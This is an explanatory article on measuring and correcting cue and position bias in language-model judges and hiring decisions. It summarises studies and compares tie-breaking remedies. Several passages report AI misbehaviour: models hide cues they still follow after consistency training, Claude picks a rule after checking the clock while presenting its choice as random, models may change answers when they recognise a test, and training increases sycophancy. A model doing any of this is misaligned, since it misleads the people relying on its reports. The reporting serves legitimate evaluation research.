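| Always picks the bold name in 40 pairs and the same applicant in the rest | 40 | 0 | 160 | 20 points |

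The recruiter's counts lie between the last two rows. In the 20 pairs where the model chose the name that wasn't in bold, it may have chosen by chance, or it may consistently avoid the bold name in some of them. She could find out by repeating the prompts, because choices made by chance vary from run to run.

If she ran each pair five times, entering all 1,000 results into McNemar's test would exaggerate her certainty, because five answers about the same two resumes are not independent. She should first combine the repeats and orders into one result per pair.

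### Does the cue still win when one option is better?

Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, used pairs with graded differences to test three model judges. The judges compared two answers to the same question and could declare a tie. The cue was a display of citations, such as source titles and sentence numbers, on one of the answers. This is how often each judge chose the answer with citations when the prompt simply asked for the better one:

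| Difference between the answers | GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | DeepSeek V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| None except the citations | 85.8% | 50.9% | 47.2% |
| The plain answer is slightly more specific | 50.5% | 10.0% | 24.5% |
| The cited answer omits a step in its support | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Citations decided many of the ties, but never made a judge choose an answer with a missing step. A constant bias toward citations would produce this result if it outweighed slight differences between answers but not clear ones. The pairs in the middle row were also close to tied for people. Both human annotators preferred the plain answer in only 1 of those 100 pairs, compared with 91 of the 100 in the bottom row.

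The cited answers were also longer, so the judges might have preferred them for their length. Zhao and colleagues tested this by adding filler instead of citations to one answer. The judges chose the other answer at least 92% of the time, so length alone doesn't explain the preference. Answers with source labels but without the quoted evidence won 58.8% of GPT-5.5's comparisons, but only 28.2% of Claude's and 9.5% of DeepSeek's.

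### Allowing the answer "equal"

*BayesJudge* proves that forced choices cannot reveal how many pairs a judge considers tied. Suppose a judge picks answer A in 60% of its comparisons. It may prefer A in 60% of pairs and B in 40%, with no ties. Or it may prefer A in 30% and B in 20%, consider the other half tied, and pick A in 60% of those ties. The recorded choices would look the same in both cases. In a simulation that replaced every tie with a random winner, the estimated share of ties was still about 10 percentage points too low after 1,000 comparisons.

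Allowing "equal" can also hide a cue. Zhao and colleagues gave Claude 1,200 comparisons of identical plain answers, and DeepSeek 400, in both orders, and every verdict was a tie. But when one answer displayed citations, its position affected how often it won. They conclude that these judges have no general position bias, and that order has an effect only when citations are present.

A constant position bias could produce the same results. Suppose the judge gives "tie" a score of 5 and two identical answers 0 each, plus 1 for whichever comes first. It calls a tie in both orders because 1 is less than 5. Now suppose citations add 4.5 to one answer. That answer wins with 5.5 when it comes first, but when it comes second it scores only 4.5 and the judge calls a tie. Position adds 1 in every case, but it changes the verdict only when something else has brought an answer to less than 1 point below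 "tie".

Exact copies can exaggerate position bias when the judge must pick one, as they did with the portfolios, and can hide it when the judge may answer "equal". Reworded pairs are less prone to both problems because the judge can't settle them just by noticing that the texts match.

#### When instructions create ties

Instructions to ignore citations removed the bias. With the strictest instruction, all three judges called a tie in every pair that differed only in its citations. But strict instructions also made the judges miss real differences. This is how often they chose the better answer when the cited one omitted a step:

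| Instruction | GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | DeepSeek V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the better answer | 100% | 100% | 99.5% |
| Don't prefer an answer merely because it looks cited | 100% | 97.5% | 96.5% |
| Ignore citation format, length and polish by themselves | 99% | 91% | 82.5% |
| Judge correctness first, then completeness, but not presentation | 99% | 71.5% | 79% |
| Call a tie if the final answers are the same | 2% | 11% | 15% |

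Almost all the other verdicts were ties. In tests of this kind, a drop in the cue's effect is therefore not enough to show that an instruction works, because the judge may have stopped distinguishing between the answers. Only the graded pairs can show whether this has happened.

The judges in the bottom row were instructed to disregard missing reasoning, and they did, so that result is less alarming than it looks. The row above it is more informative, because Claude still called a tie in 28.5% of the pairs even though the judges were instructed to use completeness to decide between equally correct answers.

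The mildest warning may have been enough. In pairs where the plain answer was slightly more specific, it reduced the cited answer's share of wins to zero for all three judges, and it lowered performance by at most 3 percentage points on pairs with clear differences.

Zhao and colleagues also tried a two-step procedure that rewrites both answers in a fixed format without citations and then compares them. The three judges chose the better answer 97% to 100% of the time, at more than five times the cost. However, the first step records missing support, so much of the judging may already happen there.

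### Why the test needs a version without the cue

The recruiter needs the plain version because models often respond unevenly. Bold type may pull the model harder towards one applicant than the other, or may not always pull it towards the applicant in bold. In *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*, Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026) asked five models which of two groups to save from death. Each group had one to ten people, and the two groups differed in gender, age, wealth, nationality or handedness.

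Each prompt contained either no cue or a cue that favoured one group, such as "I personally would prefer to save" that group. The researchers used seven kinds of cue, made each favour one group and then the other, and ran every combination of group sizes eight times, with half the runs in each order. They applied the same method to BBQ, a set of questions about social stereotypes, and DailyDilemmas, a set of everyday moral conflicts.

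The cues shifted choices by 15 percentage points on average in the life-saving task, 18 in BBQ and 12 in DailyDilemmas. Running the prompts again without a cue changed the results by only 1 to 3 points, so chance explains little of the shifts.

#### Neutral models that are easier to push one way

When a model chose both groups about equally often without a cue, it was still significantly easier to push towards one of them in 44% of cases in the life-saving task and 39% in BBQ. The figure was 9% in DailyDilemmas, where each option stands for a different value and it is less clear what a neutral result would be.

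A neutral result in this study can occur without ties. A model that always saved the larger group would choose young and old people equally often, because each group was larger in the same number of prompts. The groups were the same size in only 10 of the 100 combinations. The researchers would have to analyse those 10 separately to find out how cues break ties.

A small pilot with GPT-5.2 shows most clearly what a test without a plain version can miss. The model had to decide which patients to treat first after a disaster. Some had come by private ambulance from a residential community, and others had walked over from a bus station. In some prompts, the chief of emergency medicine preferred one of the groups:

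| The chief's preference | Chose the ambulance patients | Chose the patients on foot |
|---|---|---|
| None mentioned | 53% | 47% |
| Ambulance patients | 12% | 88% |
| Patients on foot | 19% | 81% |

Mentioning the chief's preference, whichever option it favored, made the model choose the patients on foot much more often. If we compared only the last two rows, which differ by 7 points, we would miss this effect and conclude that the preference hardly mattered. Subtracting one cue direction from the other removes any effect that they share, however large.

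#### Cues that backfire

When the chief preferred the ambulance patients, the model shifted away from them, which Blandfort and colleagues call a backfire. Backfires made up 18% of the significant effects in the life-saving task and 10.5% in BBQ, but almost none in DailyDilemmas. Without reasoning, about three quarters of GPT-5.2's significant effects in the first two tasks were backfires, while DeepSeek V3.2 had hardly any.

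A model that is sensitive to a cue can look steady if the cue sometimes backfires. If the cue shifts the model's choice toward the cued option in 40 of the recruiter's pairs and away from it in another 40, the net effect is zero, as it would be if the model switched at random. She can tell these cases apart by repeating the pairs and checking whether the same ones backfire.

When a cue backfired, the models' written reasoning often mentioned fairness or discrimination, so some models may have chosen against the cue because it resembled pressure to discriminate. That would also explain why vague claims and surveys backfired most often, but a model's stated reasons are weak evidence of what caused its choice.

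The researchers also asked models afterwards whether anything in the prompt had tried to influence them. In cases with a significant backfire, the model identified the cue but denied that it had affected the choice in 78% of answers. Many of these denials may be correct, as with the identical stockings, because a cue can shift the totals without changing most of the choices.

#### What reasoning changed

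Reasoning reduced the effect of the user's preference, emotional appeals and role-play on the models' choices by 65% on average in the life-saving task, but by only 5% to 26% in BBQ. In both tasks, it more than tripled the effect of three examples of earlier choices in which the favoured group won even though it had fewer people.

An auditor who tested only emotional appeals could therefore conclude that reasoning protects a model, while one who tested only examples could conclude the opposite. The test has to use the kinds of cue the model will receive in practice.

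### Inconsistency or a lean in one direction?

A judge that changes its answer at random makes a ranking less reliable but doesn't consistently help any candidate, whereas a judge that leans towards one position consistently helps whichever candidate is placed there. Repeating an identical prompt measures the random changes, and moving the cue measures the lean towards a position. A study that mixes the two is hard to interpret.

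Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two older OpenAI models compare pairs of answers to 29 tasks, 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the judge's most common verdict on the same pair. On eight tasks, more than 20% did. When the judges scored the answers separately on a ten-point scale, the average difference between paired answers was 0.19 points for one judge and 0.36 for the other, so many of the comparisons were probably close.

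The study reports a significant lean towards the first answer in GPT-4o-mini, which favoured answer A on 21 of the 29 tasks. GPT-4.1-mini favoured A on 17, which chance could easily explain. But the meaning of these figures depends on whether "A" refers to a position or to a particular answer, because the paper says the order varied at random between the 50 runs. If A was whichever answer came first, a judge that always preferred the same answer would say "A" about half the time, and the study would wrongly count it as inconsistent. If A was always the same answer, the inconsistency figures make sense, but a preference for A would not show a preference for the first position.

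The second reading seems more likely because the judges gave the same verdict all 50 times on many tasks where one answer seemed clearly better. GPT-4o-mini had written every answer A, so it may have preferred its own style, as Yagubyan acknowledges. The study is better evidence of inconsistency than of a lean, but it covers only a small set of tasks and two models from one company. Some of the inconsistency may come from the changing order rather than from chance.

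#### Separating the two in the same data

*BayesJudge* compares the two orders directly. Three judges saw 1,000 pairs of news summaries in both orders, at temperature 0. The table shows the pairs in which the order changed the verdict:

| Judge | First place won both times | Second place won both times | Tie in one order only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 27 | 273 | 29 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 38 | 68 | 36 |
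| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1 | 794 | 113 |

The net effects are 25, 3 and 79 points towards the second summary. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its verdict most often and almost always in the same direction, so its inconsistency is nearly all position bias. DeepSeek changed its verdict far less often, and its changes favoured one direction much less strongly. The paper treats DeepSeek as practically unbiased, but McNemar's statistic for 68 against 38 is 8.5, which would occur by chance less than once in 200 tests. Some pairs share articles, so they aren't fully independent and the statistic overstates the evidence.

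People called the summaries equal in only about 15% of their judgments, so many of Claude's 908 changes probably involved pairs in which one summary was better. The method would work the same way on equal pairs. *BayesJudge* notes that the method could extend to any cue that moves when the options swap places, such as a difference in length, but the researchers haven't tested this.

#### How many repeats are enough?

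Too few repeats can make chance look like an effect of the prompt. Feng, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges*, showed this by giving judges identical prompts labelled as if they were different. With two runs of each, the usual calculation found a difference between the "versions" even though there was none. They corrected it by comparing separate runs:

effect of the version = agreement between runs of the same version − agreement between runs of versions drawn at random

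Suppose a model picks the bold applicant 80% of the time. Two runs agree 68% of the time when the same name is in bold, but only 32% of the time when different names are. For a model that flips a coin, both figures are 50%. The last term of the formula is the average of the two figures, because two versions drawn at random are the same half the time. The effect is therefore 68% − 50% = 18 percentage points for the first model and zero for the second.

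The correction can change which judge looks more reliable. Alibaba's Qwen3.6 seemed more sensitive to prompt wording than Google's Gemma 3, but most of Qwen's apparent sensitivity was due to chance, and after the correction it was the less sensitive of the two.

Setting the temperature to 0 made the Qwen judge more consistent across identical runs but more dependent on irrelevant features of the prompt. Disagreement between runs fell from 35% to less than 1%, while the measured effect of order more than tripled and the effect of wording grew almost fivefold. In Yagubyan's study, repeats at temperature 0 still disagreed 2.8% of the time for one judge and 7.9% for the other.

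An evenly split vote can also look like a tie when one answer is better. Feng and colleagues had Qwen vote four times on each pair of answers, twice in each order. At temperature 0, the votes split evenly on 929 pairs. On 905 of those, all four votes went to whichever answer came first. Each pair had a right answer, so these 905 splits came from the order of the answers rather than from equal quality.

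### False alarms

A significant result can be misleading simply because the auditor ran many tests. An auditor who tries 20 cues that have no effect, at a 5% threshold, will find on average one that seems to work. After Blandfort and colleagues corrected for the number of tests, the share of neutral BBQ cases that were easier to push one way fell from 39% to 29%, though the share barely changed in the life-saving task.

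#### Pairs that are not really equal

An unnoticed difference in quality between two applicants can't by itself make bold type appear to matter in a cue-swap test, because both versions use the same two resumes. But the recruiter may think the bold type broke a tie when it actually overrode a small advantage. Sorting the pairs by how often each applicant wins without a cue would help her distinguish these cases, just as it helps separate fragile preferences from indifference.

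Unequal pairs are a bigger problem when the cue stays on the same option. Zhao and colleagues also used 1,000 pairs of naturally occurring answers, in which the answer with citations differed from the other in additional ways. GPT-5.5 chose the answer with citations 93.5% of the time. Two annotators checked 200 of these pairs and agreed that 183 were equivalent. Even if the answer with citations was better in all of the other 17, that would justify only 8.5% of the choices, so hidden differences can't explain most of the preference, though they could explain a much larger part of a small effect.

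Annotators can also overlook a difference that a model detects, so their agreement that two answers are equal doesn't prove an exact tie. It shows that the answers are equal for the annotators' purposes, which may be all the employer needs.

#### Cues that carry information

Zhao and colleagues found that when GPT-5.5 chose the cited version of two otherwise identical answers, its explanation always mentioned sources or citations. If the prompt asks only which answer is "better overall", favoring the cited version may be a sensible interpretation of the question, since sources help a reader check the answer. The preference becomes a bias once the instructions say that only the content counts.

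The effect of examples in the life-saving task is ambiguous for the same reason. After seeing examples that favoured right-handed people, Grok 4.1 Fast looked for a rule that would make right-handed people more valuable. The model was wrong to treat handedness as important, but people often give a model examples to show which rule to follow.

The model might treat even bold type as a sign that the employer prefers a candidate. To test this, the recruiter could run another version with a prompt stating that the software bolds names at random. If the effect disappears, the model was probably treating the bold type as information. If the effect stays, that explanation is much less likely.

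An uneven response to cues can be desirable. In BBQ, models tended to link negative traits with people on low incomes, and cues against that stereotype influenced them much more than cues in favour of it. An employer would prefer such a model to one that anyone could push equally far in either direction.

#### Models that recognise the test

Two resumes that differ only in a name associated with a racial group look like a test of racial bias. A model that recognises the test may answer "equal" when it would pick one applicant in ordinary use, which would hide a bias. Or it may favour the minority applicant to avoid seeming prejudiced, which would suggest a bias that is absent in ordinary use. Blandfort and colleagues found some mentions of evaluation in the models' reasoning, but considered it a secondary influence in their experiments.

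Realistic prompts make this less likely. The recruiter can show only one version of a pair in each conversation, use resumes that differ in ordinary ways, and mix the test pairs with real ones. In a separate run, she can also ask the model whether each prompt looks like a test, then check whether the cue has a different effect in the prompts it flags. A difference would be a warning sign but not proof, because the flagged prompts may be unusual in other ways.

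Real decisions can be used to test whether list order affects the model's choices, and they give the model no artificial test to recognise. If the hiring software shuffles every pair of applicants and records the order, the first applicant should win about half the time if order has no effect. If the first applicant wins 560 of 1,000 independent decisions, chance is an unlikely explanation. But each real pair appears only once, so these records can't show whether position was breaking ties or leading the model to choose weaker applicants.

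## What a system can do with a tie instead

If the order of a list has been settling close choices between applicants, the employer needs something else to settle them. There are six main alternatives:

| Alternative | What it fixes | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Declare a tie or abstain | The cue no longer picks a winner | Someone still has to decide |
| Ask for the missing criterion | The user's own standards settle the choice | Time, and the user may have no answer |
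| Apply a stated secondary rule | Anyone can predict and check the result | The same people may keep losing |
| Draw lots | Tied applicants get equal chances | Slightly worse options sometimes win, and many people dislike lotteries |
| Judge in both orders and combine the results | The effect of position largely cancels out | Twice as many requests, and other cues remain |
| Train the model to ignore the cue | No extra work for each decision | The model may ignore useful hints, or stop mentioning cues that it still follows |

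A system can combine several of these options, for example by asking for a missing criterion first and drawing lots only if the applicants are still tied.

### A trilemma for questions that don't determine their answer

Venugopal (2026), in *A CAP-like Trilemma for Large Language Models*, argues that some cost is unavoidable. The name comes from the CAP theorem in computer science. When the connection between parts of a distributed database fails, the database must either refuse some requests or risk returning out-of-date answers. Venugopal conjectures that language models face a similar problem when the information in a question fits more than one answer. No response can then be all of these:

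- **Correct:** the answer follows from the information given.
- **Unbiased:** the model doesn't favour one answer unless that information supports it.
- **Useful:** the model gives a concrete answer.

The paper's example is a scholarship. Student A has a grade average of 9.5 and moderate financial need, and student B has 8.7 and severe need. Who should receive it? If merit comes first, the answer is A, and if need comes first, it is B. A rule could also combine the two:

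score = α × grades + (1 − α) × need

A high α favours A and a low α favours B, but the user hasn't specified α. To name a student, the model has to choose the criterion on its own. It can avoid bias by asking the user which matters more, but then the user still doesn't have a name.

Even a value for α might not settle the choice, because the result can also depend on how grades and need are scored. Suppose α is 0.7. If grades count as a fraction of 10, and moderate and severe need count as 0.5 and 1, B wins by 0.91 to 0.82. If the student who ranks higher on each measure gets 1 and the other gets 0, A wins by 0.7 to 0.3.

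Under Venugopal's formal argument, a model can only choose whether to decide, although the word "trilemma" suggests that it could keep any two of the three properties. The information entails neither student, so naming one is never correct in this strict sense, and the argument also counts naming either one as bias. A model that asks for the criterion instead stays both correct and unbiased.

The paper's practical advice relies on looser definitions. Venugopal recommends asking for a criterion when the user has given none, answering conditionally when several are plausible, and stating an assumption when the user needs a decision. A conditional answer such as "If the scholarship rewards merit, choose A; if it goes by need, choose B" is correct under each criterion and shows the user that the choice depends on which one applies.

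#### Is every unrequested criterion a bias?

Venugopal uses "bias" for any preference or ranking rule that the available information doesn't justify. This definition is very broad. Suppose someone asks which of two flights to book, and the flights are identical except that one costs $100 less. They haven't said that price matters, but it would be odd to call a model biased for recommending the cheaper flight.

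Venugopal allows criteria that are "otherwise justified". If the scholarship exists for students who couldn't afford to study without it, financial need is a justified criterion even if the user never mentions it. But the main task is then to decide what justifies a criterion, and the formal argument doesn't help with that.

The broad definition also treats need and list position alike. A model that picks B because B is listed first has no relevant reason for its choice, but need is a reason for awarding a scholarship. A model that prioritizes need without being asked has used its discretion, perhaps too freely, and a user who sees that it relied on need can disagree.

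#### Does an announced lottery escape?

Suppose the system replies, "Nothing you have told me separates these students, so I drew lots, and B won." The paper defines bias as presenting an option as uniquely preferable without stating an assumption, so this reply isn't biased by that definition. But by the paper's formal argument, naming either student is biased, so this reply fails, as would any other decision. The definition is the better account of bias, because a fair draw favours nobody.

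Correctness is harder to establish, because B's win in the draw justifies giving B the scholarship only if the user accepts that a draw settles ties. If the user agreed to this beforehand, the reply is correct, unbiased and useful. An announced lottery can therefore avoid the trilemma, but only by adding a rule to the information the user supplied.

A coin flip may also be the wrong remedy here. The students only seem tied because the user hasn't said what the scholarship is for. If she would have put need first, a coin flip picks the wrong student half the time. It makes more sense to ask her first.

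### Declining to choose

When the applicants are tied on every criterion the employer cares about, asking for another criterion won't help, but the model can still decline to choose. Venugopal points out that the answer "both options are equally good" may itself be an unsupported claim. Behrens and Schultz may be incomparable rather than equal, so "neither is clearly better" is a safer option to put in the prompt.

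Abstention can go too far, as it did with the model that declined to choose in a quarter of the resume pairs where one applicant was better, and with the judges that stopped detecting missing steps. It also doesn't remove bias from the choices the model still makes.

*To Compare, or Not to Compare* (Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues, 2026) added "Prefer not to answer" as an option in five tests of social bias. On one test, in which the model decides who gets some advantage, DeepSeek's distilled version of Qwen 32B declined 88% of the time. When it did pick someone, the gap between men and women was 31 percentage points, the same as when it had to choose. But those picks were only 12% of its answers, so the gap across all answers fell from 31 points to about 4.

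With the extra option, the gap among the remaining picks changed by at least 5 points in 23 of the 50 combinations of model and test in Marcuzzi and colleagues' main gender results, sometimes up and sometimes down. They describe the effect on that gap as marginal. Abstention reduced the number of choices the bias could affect, but the bias would return if the software later required a name.

### A stated secondary rule

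An employer who has to break a tie can choose a rule in advance, such as going by the date of application. Ordinary software can apply the rule without consulting the model, so nothing in the prompt can affect the result. Applicants can also check that the employer followed the rule, and object if they think it is a bad one.

The drawback is that a fixed rule can favour the same people every time. In *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024) discuss "patterned inequality", in which one success makes later ones more likely. A rule that gives ties to the applicant with more experience would create this inequality, because whoever wins the first job has more experience when applying for the next.

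This matters less when the options aren't people. A model that always recommends the cheaper of two equally good toothbrushes treats nobody unfairly.

### The case for drawing lots

The best-known argument for lotteries comes from John Broome's essay "Fairness" (1990), which Jain and colleagues apply to machine learning. Broome says a person has a claim to a good if they are owed it for reasons of fairness. Suppose two patients have equal claims to the only available kidney. Simply giving it to one of them overrides the other's claim. A lottery at least gives both a chance, which Broome calls a "surrogate satisfaction" of the claim.

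Saunders (2008), in *The equality of lotteries*, likewise argues that lotteries are fair because they give each person an equal chance, and that this can be a reason to prefer an artificial lottery to a "natural" one that may be biased. The order in which job applications arrive is a natural lottery of this kind, since it may favour people who hear about jobs early.

Even Broome thinks other things matter besides fairness. *Treating Broome Fairly* quotes his view that people with equal claims are treated with perfect fairness even if none of them gets anything. On that view, rejecting both Behrens and Schultz would be perfectly fair but would leave the job unfilled, which shows a limit of the argument. In *Kamm on fairness*, Broome (1998) considers a case where you can save either five people or one. He argues that tossing a coin is the only fair procedure, but that you should save the five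 anyway because the greater good outweighs fairness.

#### Lotteries when the options are nearly equal

Broome thinks that someone whose claim is only slightly weaker should still have a chance, so he favours a weighted lottery, in which a stronger claim gives a better chance of winning. Jain and colleagues illustrate this with two patients who need the same kidney and whose probabilities of surviving with it are 0.51 and 0.49.

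They also discuss an objection from Brad Hooker, which they adapt to patients with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01. It would seem very unfair if the second patient won. One might think that a lottery also wastes far more kidneys in this case, but it doesn't. If each patient's chance of winning equals their chance of survival, the kidney saves a life with these probabilities:

| Survival chances | Stronger claim always wins | Weighted lottery | Cost of the lottery |
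|---|---|---|---|
| 51% and 49% | 51% | 50.02% | 0.98 points |
| 75% and 25% | 75% | 62.5% | 12.5 points |
| 99% and 1% | 99% | 98.02% | 0.98 points |

The weighted lottery's loss is the same in the first and last rows because the weaker patient hardly ever wins when the difference is extreme. Hooker's objection is therefore about the rare draw that a much weaker patient wins, rather than the average result. The loss is largest when one patient is clearly but not overwhelmingly better placed.

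Jain and colleagues suggest limiting the lottery to people near the cut-off. With 200 applicants for 50 interviews, for example, the top 25 could get interviews automatically while the next 50 enter a draw for the other 25. They tested this on Swiss data, allocating places in support programmes based on predictions of who would stay unemployed for at least a year. About 63% of the people chosen without a lottery did stay unemployed that long, and the lottery lowered that share by just 0.8%.

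A further refinement is to hold the lottery among people whose ranking is uncertain. The researchers trained 11 versions of a model on different samples of the data. Anyone selected by every version got a place, and those selected by only some versions entered a weighted draw. With one type of model, a random forest, this allocated 32% of the places by lottery and lowered the success rate by 0.2 percentage points. A draw of the same size among people near the cut-off lowered it by 0.6 points.

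Lotteries can also keep the same people from being rejected everywhere. In simulations with more than two decision-makers, the share of people rejected by all of them fell by more than 20% with partial lotteries that gave up 2% of expected benefit. But Jain and colleagues don't recommend lotteries for every decision, such as criminal verdicts, because a court has to establish whether each defendant is guilty, and defendants don't compete for a limited number of acquittals.

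#### Why people resist lotteries

Saunders notes that a lottery for school places in Brighton and Hove, England, drew considerable public outcry. In Slovic's typist experiment, too, one employee rejected a coin flip even after the interviewer insisted that the candidates were equal.

Some of this resistance may come from doubt that the options are tied. A parent who thinks their child has a stronger claim to a school place won't be satisfied by an equal chance. An employer can answer that doubt by publishing the criteria and showing that the applicants tied on them, but this is harder when a language model judged the applicants.

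### A model is a poor coin

The employer should not ask the model to run the draw. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) asked one model for uniformly random choices, 200 times in each format. The model answered "heads" in 85% of coin flips and 7 in 97% of requests for a number from 1 to 10. When choosing from 1 to 100, it picked 42 in 78% of cases, and when told not to pick 42, it picked 37 in 52%. If heads always meant the first applicant, using the model's coin flips would introduce a strong position bias.

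Weighted lotteries are no easier for models. In *Failure to Mix* (2025), models asked to choose option A with a given probability almost never chose it when the probability was below 50% and almost always chose it when the probability was above 50%. A model like this would give the kidney nearly every time to a patient who was supposed to have a 51% chance of getting it.

Telling a model to answer randomly works for some models but not others. On a test that pairs a stereotype with its opposite, Marcuzzi and colleagues found that this instruction barely changed Llama 3.1 70B's gap, from 61 points to 59, but cut GPT-OSS-120B's from 65 to 3. They treat a gap of zero as random behaviour, but a model that always answered "A" would also have one, because each pair appeared in both orders.

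#### Choosing the rule after the draw

In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) tested models as tiebreakers for a group of friends in Los Angeles who couldn't agree on what to do. The prompt named two activities and asked the model to pick one completely at random. In separate conversations, the models scored each of 100 activities from 0 to 100.

GPT-5.5 tended to pick the activities it had scored highly. The correlation between an activity's score and how often the model picked it was 0.82. It fell to 0.53 when the model could look up the exact time, and to 0.14 when it could use a coin-flip tool. These correlations measure how closely the picks followed the scores, not how far each choice was from 50%.

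The clock could have provided a fair draw if models had decided what the digits meant before looking at the time, but they often looked first. Claude Opus 4.7 did this when choosing between a hike up Mount Baldy, which it had scored at 73, and a nightclub, which it had scored at 20.5. In one run, it decided that an even number meant the first option, the hike. In another, that rule would have selected the nightclub, so it used a different rule that selected the hike. Models usually presented such picks as random.

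Betley and colleagues suggest that the coin worked better because it comes with an obvious rule, heads for the first option and tails for the second. The safest arrangement is for the employer to record which result means which applicant and then have ordinary software make the draw, so that the model has nothing to interpret.

### Judging in both orders

If position is the only problem, the system can show each pair of applicants in both orders. It can then declare a tie unless the same applicant wins both times, or it can average the two results. *Fragile Preferences* warns that averaging often gives both options the same score when the position bias is strong.

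*Fragile Preferences* also objects to shuffling the options and asking once, because this only randomises which option benefits from the bias. That is fair to applicants who are tied, but chance then also decides between applicants who aren't. Neither method removes the influence of a cue that stays with the applicant when the order changes, such as a name.

#### What a higher temperature can recover

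*Fragile Preferences* proposes that its temperature test can also be a remedy if the system chooses whichever option wins more often. In the paper's example, the options are worth 5 and 5.1, and first place adds 0.2. If sampling changes the first option's score by a random amount between −0.4 and 0.4, the better option wins 87.5% of the time when it comes first and 37.5% when it comes second, which averages 62.5% across the two orders.

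About 125 answers would give an 80% chance of detecting a preference that clear. But if the same values are logits and the temperature is 1, the better option wins only 52.5% of the time, and detecting that preference would take about 3,200 answers. The method works well only if the preference is large compared with the randomness from sampling.

The paper also suggests measuring the strength of a preference by win rate, so an option that wins 80% of the time has a bigger lead than one that wins 60%. This can mislead when the position bias differs between pairs. Averaging the log-odds from the two orders is more accurate. In the earlier example, Schultz won 98.9% of the time in one position and 2.9% in the other, so his log-odds are 4.5 and −3.5. Their average of 0.5 is his lead without the bias.

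This method recovers the model's preference, which may still depend on names or a misreading of the job. It also detected no significant preference in seven of the study's 12 resume pairs, so an employer would still need another way to choose between those resumes.

The direction of the position bias may also be useful. Models tended to favour the first option when both were good and the second when both were poor, so *Fragile Preferences* suggests using a strong order effect to trigger a further review. However, the quality level at which the preference switches varies between models. With the "good" resumes, Llama 3 8B favoured the first and GPT-4o-mini the second.

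### Training the model to ignore the cue

Consistency training teaches a model to behave the same way with and without a cue. One established method, bias-augmented consistency training, records the model's response to a prompt without the cue, then trains the model to give that response when the cue is present. Because the recorded response doesn't mention the cue, the model may learn to stop mentioning cues without learning to ignore them.

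Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, try to avoid this by training only on how often the model gives the cued answer:

1. The model answers a question 128 times with the cue and 128 times without it.
2. Software calculates how often it gives the cued answer in each case, for example 40% with the cue and 5% without.
3. Each response to the prompt with the cue earns a reward of −(rate with cue − rate without) × (m − rate with cue), where m is 1 if the response gives the cued answer and 0 if it doesn't.

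With these rates, the reward is −0.35 × 0.6 = −0.21 for following the cue and +0.14 for not following it. Both rewards approach zero as the two rates converge. The reward doesn't depend on the reasoning, so the model can still mention the cue.

#### Six cues and two models

The researchers used six kinds of cue, each of which pointed to a wrong answer in a multiple-choice question:

- **Suggested answer:** the user hints at agreeing with one option.
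- **Distractor fact:** the prompt includes an irrelevant "fun fact" about an option.
- **Distractor argument:** the user passes on someone else's argument for an option.
- **Post hoc:** the conversation already contains a wrong answer in the model's name, and the user asks for the reasoning.
- **Black squares:** a small square marks the right answer in several examples, then a wrong one in the real question.
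- **Wrong examples:** the examples before the question all have wrong answers.

They trained Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-OSS 20B on the distractor argument alone, then tested all six cues on difficult questions from Humanity's Last Exam. They counted how often adding a cue switched a model to the cued answer, and how often the response mentioned the cue when this happened:

| | Established method | Rate matching |
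|---|---|---|
| Switches, cue used in training | Fell in both models, and by more | Fell in both models |
| Switches, average of the other five | Fell in Llama but not in GPT-OSS | Fell in both models |
| Mentions, cue used in training | Fell in both models | Fell in GPT-OSS only |
| Mentions, average of the other five | Fell in both models | Rose in GPT-OSS, with no significant fall in Llama |

The established method failed to generalise in GPT-OSS mainly because it made the model more likely to stick to a wrong answer already in the conversation. The fall in mentions of the cue is worrying because it occurred in responses that had switched to the cued answer. These answers still appeared to follow the cue, but someone reading the reasoning would be less likely to notice it.

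Some switches were probably due to chance, since Imran and colleagues compared one response with the cue and one without it. But switches towards the cued answer were much more common than switches away from it, so chance can't explain most of them.

Rate matching needed 64 training questions, compared with 2,048 for the established method. But it used 256 responses to each question, so each question took far more computation.

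#### Consistency is not an equal chance

A list always has an order, so the model has no neutral version to imitate. Rate matching can instead use the average of the model's rates under the two orders as its target. If a model picks Behrens 90% of the time when she comes first and 20% when she comes second, training would move both rates towards 55%. Imran and colleagues describe this option but didn't test it on position bias.

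Even if it worked, Schultz might not get a fair chance. A model that picked Behrens 55% of the time in both orders would pick her every time under greedy decoding, so its choices would be consistent but Schultz would lose every tie.

Training can also make a model ignore cues it should follow. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026) compared four methods in two small models and found that all of them reduced the influence of both right and wrong cues. The effect appeared mostly when the cue came before the answer options, as it had in training. A shopping assistant trained this way might overlook a helpful remark about what the customer needs but still follow an irrelevant one at the end of the prompt.

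The results may also depend on the model's existing faults. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani tested seven methods on 108 models deliberately trained to misbehave. Consistency training generally reduced reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored), but it increased sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). An employer who uses such training would therefore need to repeat the cue-swap test afterwards, including cues and positions the training didn't cover.
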